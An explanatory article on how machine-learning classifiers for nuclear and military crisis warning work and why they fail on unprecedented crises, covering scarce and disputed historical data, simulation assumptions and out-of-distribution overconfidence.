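# Machine-learning crisis warning and the unprecedented crisis: what happens when a classifier trained on history meets a new situation

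## What crisis classifiers do and where they are used

A crisis classifier is a computer model that takes observations of a military or political situation and outputs a category, such as exercise or attack preparation, or a probability of attack. Suppose a country's mobile missile launchers leave their garrison and scatter into nearby forest, and the units that operate them stop using their radios. This could be an annual field exercise, a show of resolve to a rival, a precaution by a government that fears a first strike, or the last days before a launch. Where an experienced analyst would draw on years of watching that army, a classifier computes its answer by comparing the observations with a stored collection of past cases.

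### From past cases to a warning

Developers usually build such a model with supervised learning, in which a program derives a rule from examples whose answers people already know. Here the examples are past episodes. People describe each one by its indicators, the observable signs that serve as inputs, such as whether launchers dispersed, radios went quiet, or the government had announced an exercise. They then attach a label, the category they think the episode belonged to. Nobody can confidently label an episode "attack preparation" before learning how it ended.

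Training consists of adjusting numbers. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models of this kind, every indicator has a weight. The model adds the weights of whichever indicators are present to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is 1 if the indicator is present and 0 if absent, each w is a weight, b is the constant, and p is the score, which the model's users read as the probability of attack. The weights start out arbitrary. The program computes p for each past case, compares it with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to make the correct label more probable. It repeats this for the whole collection until further shifts stop helping. A neural network has far more weights, often millions, and feeds its sums into further sums, so it can learn combinations of indicators. For example, radio silence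 might raise the score only when launchers have also moved.

In an invented example, the constant is −3, dispersal adds 1.5, radio silence adds 1 and a prior announcement subtracts 2. For the launchers in the forest, with silent radios and no announcement, z is −0.5 and the score is about 0.38. If the government had announced an exercise, z would be −2.5 and the score about 0.08. No term in the calculation represents what the rival's leaders want. The announcement lowers the score because, in the past cases, announced movements mostly turned out to be exercises.

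Someone has to choose a threshold score above which the system alerts its operators. The launchers' score of 0.38 would set off an alert with a threshold of 0.3, but not with one of 0.5. An alert when no attack is coming is a false alarm, and no alert when one is coming is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both unless real attacks and harmless episodes never receive similar scores. Where to put the threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other, which cannot be determined from the past cases.

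### Tactical warning, strategic warning and conflict forecasting

Three different jobs go by the name of warning, and they have very unequal stocks of past data.

Tactical warning means detecting an attack already under way, for example with infrared satellites that register the heat of a rocket motor and radars that then follow the missile. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, today's missile-warning software identifies a launch and its trajectory by set rules, and human operators validate the result. Learned models could plausibly take over part of this work because there are examples to train them on. Austin Long, a nuclear scholar at MIT, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that software could combine data from previous missile launches with live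 sensor readings. A model can learn from such data what a missile looks like, but the data include no nuclear missile attack, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may detect launches well and still lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat.

Strategic warning is a judgement, before any launch, that an opponent is preparing to attack. The launchers in the forest are an example. People still do most of this work, using indicators of readiness, movement and political intent. For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) interviewed British and American officials, academics and firms, and reported that intelligence agencies used some AI tools for particular purposes but had not adopted them on a large scale. They found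 no system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, partly because data was scarce and partly because an attack can depend on a few leaders whose decisions may be impulsive, opportunistic or deliberately disguised.

Forecasting of political violence covers a wider field, including coups, civil wars and unrest. Some models give each country a risk score and look years ahead, while others try to locate events within days or weeks. Input data are plentiful, since news text, satellite images and records of people's movements keep accumulating, but records of past outcomes are scarce. Most repositories of conflict data hold dozens or hundreds of samples at best, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues, who would like tens of thousands. A strategic-warning model for one rival's missile force could use only a small fraction of those samples, because records of coups help little in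 interpreting launcher movements. Classifiers therefore have the most examples for recognising objects and the fewest for judging intentions.

### What makes a crisis unprecedented

One way a crisis can differ from past cases is by including an input that none of them contained. A possible example is Russia placing nuclear weapons in low Earth orbit, which space-policy specialist Peter Hays says may happen in *On the Precipice* (2026), a study of American nuclear command systems. A dataset built around launchers, bombers and submarines has no variable for orbital weapons.

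A crisis can also be new because it combines familiar inputs. A model's past cases may include large exchanges of conventional fire and tense stand-offs between nuclear-armed states, but never both together. The large-scale conventional exchanges between India and Pakistan combined the two, and Hays lists them among the challenges that the 1960s warning architecture was not designed for.

Familiar inputs in a familiar combination may also come to mean something else. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, considers AI-enhanced surveillance that could reliably locate mobile launchers. A government facing such surveillance would have a new reason to move its launchers often and keep their radios off. Dispersal and radio silence, which might have signalled preparation for an attack in past cases, would now signal fear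 of one, so a classifier trained on those cases would tend to raise false alarms. A classifier could also miss a real attack, because a government that knows its rival has grown used to an annual exercise could prepare an attack under cover of it. The inputs would look normal in both cases, which makes a change of meaning harder to spot than a new weapon.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Public accounts describe American systems at very different stages. Here, "fielded" systems are in operational use, and "tested" systems have been tried out on real or past events. "Planned" systems are those a government or contractor is developing or seeking to buy, while "proposed" systems exist only as an analyst's suggestion. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, issued a purchase request for one planned system, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis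 Engine*. Peck (2026) reported the search on 11 September 2026 in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*.

| System or use | Status | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| US missile warning from infrared satellites and radar | Fielded | Highly automated, but rule-based in Mishra and Reiner's description; people validate the output |
| Pathfinder, at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack | Fielded | Merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, according to Mishra and Reiner |
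| First processing of satellite images at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Fielded | Machine-learning tools work alongside analysts; the images underlie much US targeting, nuclear and conventional, Long writes |
| Raven Sentry, a US military tool in Afghanistan | Fielded in a past war | Predicted Taliban attacks, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues |
| Rhombus Power, a commercial forecasting system | Fielded | Reportedly accurate predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
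| ViEWS, a conflict-forecasting competition | Tested | Compared models of conflict in Africa with one another |
| Northrop Grumman software for the US Space Force | Planned; in development in 2024 | Uses speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks, Agahi reports |
| Synthesis engine for space and missile threats | Planned; sought from vendors in September 2026 | Would merge satellite, radar and intelligence data and issue alerts with confidence scores |
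| Machine learning in the wider US nuclear systems architecture | Planned | US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, wrote in 2025 of opportunities to move towards adoption |
| Adding intelligence on a rival's nuclear readiness and patrol patterns to missile warning | Proposed | Long's suggestion |
| Matching a suspected launch against known infrared signatures | Proposed | One of several possible uses that Agahi describes |

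The nuclear-related systems in use mostly recognise objects, merge data feeds or sort images. Rhombus Power's forecast is closer to the problem of the launchers in the forest because it concerned a rival's attack that had not yet begun. But the invasion was conventional, and one reported success is weak evidence of general forecasting skill.

The Defense Innovation Unit has requested software that goes beyond object recognition to uncover "predictive threat behaviors" and attribute events to particular actors, platforms or patterns. The software should display data within five seconds of its arrival, and ideally within two. Its alerts may go to an analyst, a supervised process or an automated one. Vendors had until 24 September 2026 to respond, and the request is not evidence that anyone can deliver what the Pentagon wants. It covers space and missile threats in general and specifies no role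 in nuclear warning.

Informed people disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network of sensors, links, procedures and people that carries warnings to a president and orders to the forces. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3, but that indirect integration through neighbouring systems was "all but certain". Participants at a February 2026 roundtable of the Federation of American Scientists assumed that AI was already part of some NC3 components. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based missile warning as AI, and by that definition adoption began decades ago. The boundary of NC3 is also unclear. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks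 feed into them.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that AI for nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued on NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. If Shanahan is right about indirect routes, AI could still affect nuclear decisions, because an intelligence assessment that began with a classifier's output can reach a nuclear decision-maker who does not know that AI was involved. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that AI is increasingly entering the systems that predict a nuclear launch before it happens. The article cites government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, which are better evidence of a trend than of a working classifier.

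The Soviet Union fielded a different sort of automated system, Perimetr. Once activated, it would enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership if certain conditions held. Long treats it as an algorithmic way to delegate launch authority in advance. Perimetr relied on preset conditions, much as rule-based systems do, so it shows that a nuclear state has been willing to automate, but not whether Russian warning today uses machine learning. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not settle what software may contribute to a warning. Shanahan's statement about direct integration covers both Russia and China, but it reports only a lack of evidence about their intentions, which is a limited finding when governments keep their nuclear systems secret.

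The public can learn that a crisis classifier exists, or that an agency wants one, but secrecy hides the details needed to judge whether it works: which past cases it was trained on, which indicators it uses, where its threshold is set, and how often it erred in tests. The Federation of American Scientists expects many of the relevant systems to be specialised, classified or cut off from outside networks. DIU wants documentation of models and of training and test data, but this is for the government's own evaluation, and its contractors need staff with top-secret clearance.

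### The central worry

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that wrote its policy on autonomous weapons, argued at a debate in January 2025 that nobody has a training set for nuclear war. He said that AI systems facing a situation outside their training data are "effectively blind and unable to adapt", as Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported. Such a system might predict accurately throughout peacetime, so that its operators come to trust it, and then fail in the crisis they acquired it for.

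In 2018, RAND researchers had pointed to the missing data. Scharre's description best fits a model trained on a fixed set of labelled cases and applies less clearly to general-purpose language models.

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, took the other side of the debate. An intercontinental missile needs at most half an hour to reach its target, and every minute that software saves in recognising patterns or working out a flight path gives the president another minute to think. Long adds that the existing semi-automated process can also raise false alarms, a point critics of AI tend to leave out, and thinks the added risk from AI is probably modest by comparison.

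Both arguments are strongest for tactical warning, where the task is narrow and records of earlier launches exist. They are much weaker for the launchers in the forest. No missile is in the air, so the half-hour limit does not yet apply. The analyst's main difficulty is the lack of a comparable past case, and faster processing does not provide one.

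## What the historical record contains and what it lacks

Geist and Lohn (2018) pointed out almost seven years before Scharre that nobody has a training set for nuclear war. They did so in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper for RAND, the American research organisation, about how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040.

### RAND's workshops and the argument about data

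The paper grew out of three workshops in May and June 2017. In Santa Monica, 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers, worked through four imagined futures, including one in which Russia gains a significant lead in nuclear arms and one in which a collapsing North Korea lashes out at its neighbours. They filled in the details of each country's forces and sensors and looked for places where a government might want AI. In San Francisco, 19 participants (seven from AI, five from national security, three from both fields and four from neither) debated whether AI could track hidden missile launchers, whether it should advise leaders in a crisis, and what they could learn from nuclear arms control about controlling AI. In Arlington, Virginia, 15 people, including officials from the US Army and the State Department, considered how they would handle the problems the earlier groups had raised.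 The workshops produced informed opinion, but nobody trained or tested a model. Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly damage nuclear stability, but they disagreed about how and why.

Geist and Lohn argue briefly that there is "a complete lack of real training data", because there has been no nuclear attack since 1945 and never an exchange of nuclear strikes. They add that simulations, wargames and exercises might ease the problem, and that the same lack of data limits what humans can learn. An adversary could also corrupt the data that do exist, for instance by setting false precedents.

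They sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents", who cared more about technology than strategy, thought the data insufficient and the problem too complex even for advanced AI. This group doubted that any system would collect the data it needed, or tell real launchers from decoys, by 2040. They thought interpreting the inputs to an escalation decision was so broad a task that a machine better than people at it would be better than people at everything. They therefore expected AI to change little.

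"Alarmists" expected AI to upset the nuclear balance, and some would keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions. Their case does not depend on the amount of data, because an algorithm that barely works could still frighten an adversary, and could fail if anyone relied on it. Some had seen earlier attempts at such algorithms produce inept results. "Subversionists" regarded data as a target. An enemy could tamper with the training cases, or move its forces and time its statements so that an already trained model chose the wrong category.

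The Complacents may well be right about the data, but AI could still have a large effect, because governments sometimes adopt things that work badly. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, includes a lack of good-quality data among the factors that could limit or slow the adoption of AI in the nuclear domain. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists a shortage of training data among the barriers to letting machines make nuclear decisions. Launch authority is the most demanding case, though, and a classifier that only advises analysts has to meet a lower standard. Geist and Lohn feared that AI's success at everyday tasks would build unwarranted confidence in it for nuclear ones.

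"Complete lack" is literally true of nuclear war, but a crisis classifier may only have to distinguish preparation for an attack from an exercise, and armies have prepared a great many attacks. How much the lack matters depends largely on whether other cases can stand in for the missing ones.

### How many cases there are

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are poor guides to a present-day crisis. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, had invented them during the same war, and had no nuclear retaliation to fear. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, give these among their reasons for not simply using the historical rate of one nuclear war in 72 years as the annual risk. They compiled a wider set of incidents that might have turned into nuclear war, including the Cuban missile crisis and a 1980 false alarm in which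 a faulty computer chip led American bomber crews to prepare for take-off.

Bennett's *Historical Case Study* separates episodes in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons from close calls that could have led to accidental or unauthorised use. He deliberately defines "contemplated" broadly, to include any episode in which at least one top leader advocated nuclear use in a high-level meeting or ordered nuclear forces onto heightened alert during a crisis. His list overlaps with that of Baum and colleagues, so adding their totals would count some incidents twice.

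International crises are far more numerous. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project counts an episode as a crisis when a government perceives a threat to its core values, has limited time to respond, and faces a raised probability of military hostilities. Version 16 of its dataset covers a little over a century. In *Introducing ICBe*, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2024) recorded, sentence by sentence, who did, said or thought what in the project's written narratives. Their categories include mobilisations, alerts and exercises, which makes ICBe the public dataset closest in form to a list of indicators.

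Few of these crises set two nuclear powers against each other. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) lists those that did in 52 entries. But a re-analysis, *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev 2013), explains that each pair of countries appears twice, once from each side. The pairs come from 20 separate crises, according to South Asian Voices, an online publication on South Asian security.

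| Record | Period | Cases | Limit as training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attacks | 1945 | 2 bombings in one war | The target had no nuclear weapons |
| Incidents listed by Baum and colleagues | Since 1945 | 60, including the Second World War | Wars, crises, accidents and technical faults together |
| Leaders contemplating nuclear use, listed by Bennett | 1948–1973 | 12 | None ended in nuclear use |
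| Accidental or unauthorised close calls, also from Bennett | Since 1945 | 13 | Many reveal little about a rival's intentions |
| International Crisis Behavior Project | 1918–2021 | 512 crises | Very few between nuclear powers |
| ICBe, the event-level version | 1918–2017 | 18,783 events from 471 crises | More detail on the same crises, not more crises |
| Crises between nuclear-armed states | 1945–2001 | 20 crises, 26 pairs of states | None ended in nuclear use |

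Twenty crises is about 4 per cent of the ICB total, and even that may be too high. Higgins and colleagues would drop three of the 26 pairs. One involves France in 1961, when it had tested a bomb but did not yet have an arsenal. Another involves Israel in 1967, when it had no confirmed usable weapon. But the list stops in 2001, so it omits the later fighting between India and Pakistan.

In a few of the 20, such as the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999, the two sides fought with conventional weapons. A developer would therefore find only a handful of examples of one nuclear power attacking another, none involving nuclear weapons. The thousands of events in ICBe barely help, because all the events in a single crisis have the same outcome.

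Having no positive cases is worse than having few. If no past case is labeled "nuclear attack", the training program can always bring its scores closer to the labels by lowering them, so it will keep lowering them for every combination of indicators. The finished model would score any crisis near zero and still be right about every case in its training data.

### Why the labels are uncertain

The peaceful end of a crisis doesn't show how close it came to disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit a launch. According to others, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine never came close to firing.

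Baum and colleagues give both versions and do not rate how close any of the incidents they describe came to nuclear war, because experts disagree. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, wrote in 2014 of "a series of disturbing close calls" since 1945, while Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argued in 2017 that nothing since the Second World War had come close.

In a training set, B-59 is labeled "no attack" under either account. The program then adjusts its weights so that the indicators present count less toward predicting an attack, just as it would after a harmless exercise. Developers could instead use a graded label, such as 0.3 for a close call, but someone would have to choose the number, and experts disagree about how close B-59 came to an attack.

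Intentions are even harder to label than outcomes. Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) classifies the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which the United States had no incentive to use nuclear weapons first. *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2019) contains a critique of that classification and Bell and Macdonald's reply. Both sides cite a 1961 briefing in which the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy that some Soviet weapons would reach America even after a pre-emptive American strike. Bell and Macdonald infer that a first strike offered no useful advantage, while Green and Long see the briefing as evidence of American superiority, since the Soviet Union would have suffered massive destruction whichever side struck first. Kennedy made remarks that support each reading.

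This is one of the most closely studied crises in history, and the dispute is about the side with the more open archives. In April 2026, Preble and Ruiz's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* was still contesting what such crises reveal about nuclear superiority. Green and Long suspect that scholars often settle ambiguous cases in favour of the theory they already hold. If so, a classifier trained on those scholars' labels would learn their theories along with the history.

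With so few cases, a handful of disputed labels can decide the result. Kroenig fitted a probit regression to the 26 pairs and found that the state with the larger arsenal tended to win. His p-value, the chance of an association at least that strong if arsenal size made no difference, was about 0.003. Higgins and colleagues corrected a data error and used a better estimate of uncertainty for small samples, which raised the p-value to 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, before they had changed any judgements about the crises themselves. Some of those judgements were also uncertain. Estimates of India's arsenal ran from effectively zero to 90 warheads and of Pakistan's from 24 to 90, so it was unclear which country had the larger arsenal in 1999 or 2001. Under reasonable alternative codings, the evidence for Kroenig's finding weakened further. Kroenig was explaining who wins crises, not predicting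 attacks, but a classifier trained on the same few cases would be just as sensitive to disputed labels, and an operator who saw only its score would have no way of knowing this.

Even recording what happened is not straightforward. The ICBe team gave each narrative to several coders and measured how often they applied the same tag to a sentence. Agreement was 31 per cent among novices and 65 per cent among experts, rising to 73 per cent after the team removed tags with too little support. Some disagreements came from fine distinctions and others from wording, since the same statement can be read as a threat to do something or a promise not to. Coders also reported low confidence in their coding of a fifth of the sentences. Douglass and colleagues observe that historians have surviving texts about events but no independent ground truth to check them against.

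The ICB definition is a further complication because it depends on what a government perceives. Researchers working with an earlier version of the data identified 109 one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994, in which one state believed it was in a crisis with an adversary that saw none. A developer who took "crisis" to mean "the other side was preparing something" would be treating one state's fear as evidence of the other's intentions. The data also leave out exercises that alarmed nobody. A classifier needs many of these to learn what harmless launcher movements look like, and they would have to come from intelligence files.

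Secrecy removes other cases from the record. Governments have strong reasons to hide nuclear close calls, and Bennett presumes that some remain unknown even to the operators involved, so any public list is a lower bound. The official American list of nuclear weapon accidents has no more than 32 entries. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), the investigative journalist says the list contains errors and omits key events.

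The surviving record is skewed toward the United States. Eleven of Bennett's twelve episodes involve American leaders or commanders weighing nuclear options, and Baum and colleagues expect that they found a relatively large share of American incidents because the United States is more open and better studied. An American agency trying to interpret activity at a rival's launchers would be learning largely from its own country's behaviour. Its classified files would help, but they hold only what its spies and sensors picked up. If a rival once prepared an attack and then called it off, those files might well list the episode as an exercise.

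### What simulated data can supply

Exercises and wargames, two remedies that Geist and Lohn mention, produce different kinds of data. Exercises use real launchers and radios, so recordings of them can teach software to recognise equipment and movements, but every recording is labelled "exercise". Wargames record the decisions of real people, who may do things the designers never thought of, but the players know that no real city is at risk.

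Computer simulation is the easiest way to produce large numbers of cases. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes a platform that would supplement good datasets with synthetic data, meaning artificially generated cases. The platform would run thousands of times to explore how conflicts might break out. Several AI researchers at RAND's San Francisco workshop expected training data to matter less as simulations improved.

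Games give some grounds for optimism. Geist and Lohn cite AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the world champion at Go, as an example of AI's rapid progress. A simulated game of Go is the same as a real one because the rules are complete and known to everyone. No such rules exist for how a frightened government behaves, so the designers of a crisis simulation have to write their own.

A model that Baum and colleagues describe shows how much can hang on such choices. In 2008 Martin Hellman estimated the yearly rate at which a crisis like Cuba's would lead to full-scale nuclear war between Russia and the United States:

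yearly rate = initiating events per year × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

P₁ is the chance that an initiating event becomes a crisis of that type, P₂ the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ the chance that this use grows into full-scale war. Hellman took 0.06 initiating events per year and a P₁ of 0.33 from history, though from only three events. He had no historical data for P₂ or P₃, so he tried values between 0.1 and 0.5 for each. The low values give about 0.0002 wars per year, or one in roughly 5,000 years, and the high values give about 0.005, or one in roughly 200 years. This 25-fold difference comes entirely from the values chosen for P₂ and P₃.

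Suppose two teams each simulate 10,000 severe crises to train a classifier. Both assume that a government preparing a nuclear attack disperses its launchers 90 per cent of the time, and that a government that is only afraid disperses them 50 per cent of the time. They differ only in their value for P₂. One team uses the low end of Hellman's range and the other uses the high end.

| | Team A | Team B |
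|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of crises that end in nuclear attack | 10% | 50% |
| Simulated attacks with dispersal | 900 | 4,500 |
| Simulated harmless crises with dispersal | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Score the model learns for dispersal | 900 / 5,400 = 0.17 | 4,500 / 7,000 = 0.64 |

With an alert threshold of 0.3, the same dispersal of launchers into the forest triggers an alert from Team B's model but not from Team A's. Simulating ten million crises would not make the scores agree, because each model would only estimate more precisely the probability implied by its team's assumptions. Testing on fresh simulated crises would not reveal which team was wrong either, because each model's probabilities would match the frequencies in its own simulator almost perfectly. If both teams had assumed that frightened governments also disperse their launchers 90 per cent of the time, dispersal would have given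 the models no information, and the scores would have been 0.1 and 0.5.

Simulation is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Baum and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of values to see which numbers affect the answer enough to need closer study. An analyst who knew that the alarm depended entirely on P₂ would at least know to question that value. Simulators can also generate combinations of indicators that history never produced, such as a large conventional war between nuclear powers that disperse their launchers, but the designers' rules would still determine how each case is labeled.

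### Whether people are any better placed

Geist and Lohn remark that people suffer from the same lack of data, which is a reasonable point because no serving officer has watched a rival prepare a nuclear attack. Judgements about whether deterrence is reliable usually rest on intuition, according to Johns Hopkins APL, an American applied physics laboratory. But people can also draw on knowledge that does not come as labelled cases.

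In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he thought an American attack with only five missiles was unlikely and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Neither reason required a record of past attacks. The first relied on an idea of doctrine, meaning how and why the other side would fight. A country that strikes first at a nuclear power wants to destroy its ability to strike back, and five missiles could not have done that to the Soviet Union. But this reasoning could have failed against an enemy that had changed its doctrine or meant to hit a few command posts first.

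Causal knowledge can also make up for a small number of cases. A statistical model compares many episodes, but a historian can trace how each step led to the next in a single one. Bennett credits such studies with showing how accident or misunderstanding might have led to nuclear use in 1962, and again in 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer raised alarm in Moscow. An analyst watching the launchers in the forest can similarly ask what else would have to happen before a launch, and look for it even if no past case contains it. Developers can write some of this knowledge into software by hand, but a model will not learn it from labels attached to dispersal and radio silence. People misjudged these crises too, as the same studies found that the risks were much higher than top leaders had realised at the time.

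It takes empathy, in the sense of working out how things look from the other side, to recognize that dispersed launchers may be a sign of fear. People often do this badly. In 2015 Russia revealed plans for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous warhead. Geist and Lohn think the Russians probably meant it as a last resort to retaliate after an American first strike, while Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

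People who reason from past cases can make much the same mistake as a classifier. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied the American decisions of 1965 to escalate the war in Vietnam, and argued that leaders use historical analogies to reason about decisions as well as to justify them. The analogies included Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, applies Khong's work to the Obama administration's use of Vietnam as an analogy for Afghanistan, and quotes Khong on leaders who choose a precedent for its "superficial similarities" to the present. People also favour cases that are easy to recall, so they may choose a vivid case over a closer one. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* considers the weakness intrinsic to reasoning by analogy, in decisions ranging from where to go on a date to whether to invade Iraq.

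An analyst who has chosen a bad analogy cannot rely on theory to correct it. The political scientist Robert Jervis described two models of how crises escalate, with opposite implications for policy. In the deterrence model, war comes when threats are not credible, so a government should be firm. In the spiral model, threats provoke counter-threats, so it should accommodate its opponent. *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) examined actions in 475 crises to see which tended to shorten a crisis and which to prolong it, and found support for neither model in its classic form. Mobilising troops on a border or sending warships to a coast can precede calm in one crisis and instability in another, depending on circumstances that both models leave out.

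That is a problem for an official who has Munich in mind, and also for a classifier that gives mobilisation a single weight, averaged over crises in which it meant different things. The official at least has to name the precedent, so colleagues can object to it. In 1965 George Ball, the under secretary of state, cited the French experience in Indochina when he urged President Johnson to stay out of a larger war, but Johnson sent the troops anyway.

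## How a classifier assigns an unfamiliar crisis to a familiar category

A crisis classifier applies the same calculation to every crisis, even one that bears little resemblance to past crises. Its output usually doesn't include a precedent that people could challenge, as colleagues can when an official chooses one.

### The forced choice

When there are only two categories, the logistic formula gives the probability p of attack preparation, and the remainder, 1 − p, goes to "no attack". For three or more categories, such as exercise, signalling and attack preparation, developers normally use the softmax formula, which turns a score for each category into a probability:

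pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

K is the number of categories and zᵢ is the score for category i. The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities add up to one. Scores of 2 for exercise, 1 for signalling and 0 for attack preparation give 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If an unfamiliar input lowers all three scores by ten, to −8, −9 and −10, every numerator shrinks by the same factor and the percentages stay the same. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so evidence that counts equally against every category does not change them.

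The classifier therefore cannot answer "none of these" unless its developers build in that option. They could add a fourth category called "other", but training it takes labelled examples, and these would be unusual past cases, which may look nothing like the next one. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, call the usual starting point the closed-world assumption, meaning that developers train and test a classifier as if every future input will come from the same source as the training data.

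### A toy model meets a solar storm

Take an invented classifier with three indicators: launcher dispersal (a), radio silence (b) and leaders moving to shelter (c). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and training has produced this score:

z = −6 + 3a + 3b + 2c

Suppose the model learned from 600 past cases, 60 of them attack preparations, which is far more than the historical record contains. Fifty cases showed all three indicators, and 44 of those were attack preparations.

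| Situation | a, b, c | z | Probability of attack preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 0, 0, 0 | −6 | 0.25% |
| Past exercise | 1, 0, 0 | −3 | 5% |
| Past attack preparation | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Solar storm during an epidemic | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Every input three times larger than any seen | 3, 3, 3 | 18 | Over 99.9999% |

In the fourth situation, an epidemic is spreading through the rival's army. Commanders move launcher crews from crowded barracks into the forest, and the country's leaders isolate themselves in a bunker. Then a solar storm disrupts radio links and the units go quiet. Nobody is planning an attack, but all three inputs are 1 and the classifier returns 88 per cent.

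A larger or more complex model would do no better with these inputs. Any function of a, b and c returns the same number when the three inputs are the same, and the storm differs from an attack preparation only in facts that nobody entered. Adding a fourth input for solar storms would not help if no past case included a storm. In logistic regression, each training case shifts a weight in proportion to (label − p) × input. If the input is zero in all 600 cases, the weight stays at its starting value. Developers often start weights at zero, in which case the storm input would have no effect on the model's output.

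This problem has already arisen in medicine. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) points out that hospital models built before COVID-19 may not have been trained on any patients with its combination of symptoms. Doctors needed those models to give less confident predictions for such patients.

The 88 per cent also means something different when applied to the storm. It accurately summarises the fifty past cases (44 out of 50), but the storm is not one of them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI decision aids for military commanders, includes early warning of war preparations among the proposed uses and suggests more careful wording for such outputs. Instead of reporting a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, a display could report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of the cases where certain indicators appeared. That wording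 gives an analyst a reason to ask whether any of those cases involved a solar storm, though the analyst still has to think of the question.

### Why confidence can rise with distance from the data

The last row of the table requires inputs that can exceed 1. This is possible if the developers replace the yes-or-no inputs with the number of launchers dispersed, hours of radio silence and number of officials moved to shelter, each scaled so that 1 is the largest amount in any past case. A crisis in which all three amounts are m times the past record scores z = −6 + 8m. At m = 1 the probability is 88 per cent, at 1.5 it is 99.75 per cent, and at 3 the chance of a harmless explanation is about one in 65 million.

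Nothing in the record justifies that certainty. Even among the most alarming past cases, 12 per cent were harmless, and nobody has seen a crisis three times as large. Moving that many officials might well be a better sign of an epidemic than of an attack. The probability rises because the score measures how far the inputs lie from the boundary where z = 0, and inputs far from the past cases can also be far from that boundary. Training fitted a slope to the region that contained data, and the formula extends that slope indefinitely beyond it.

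*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the scores of a very common type of neural network do not level off on extreme inputs, even though the network can bend where a weighted sum cannot. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region it computes every category's score as a weighted sum, like the toy model. An input multiplied by a large enough number enters a region with no outer edge and stays there as the multiplier grows. From then on, one category's score outgrows the others and its softmax probability approaches 100 per cent. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, under a condition that a normally trained network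 is very unlikely to violate.

Hein and colleagues also tested this by feeding random noise to image classifiers and multiplying it until the classifier was 99.9 per cent confident of some category. The median multiplier was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and ranged from 8.1 to 28.1 for three networks trained on photographs. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because pixel brightness has a maximum, but counts of launchers or hours of silence have no such fixed maximum.

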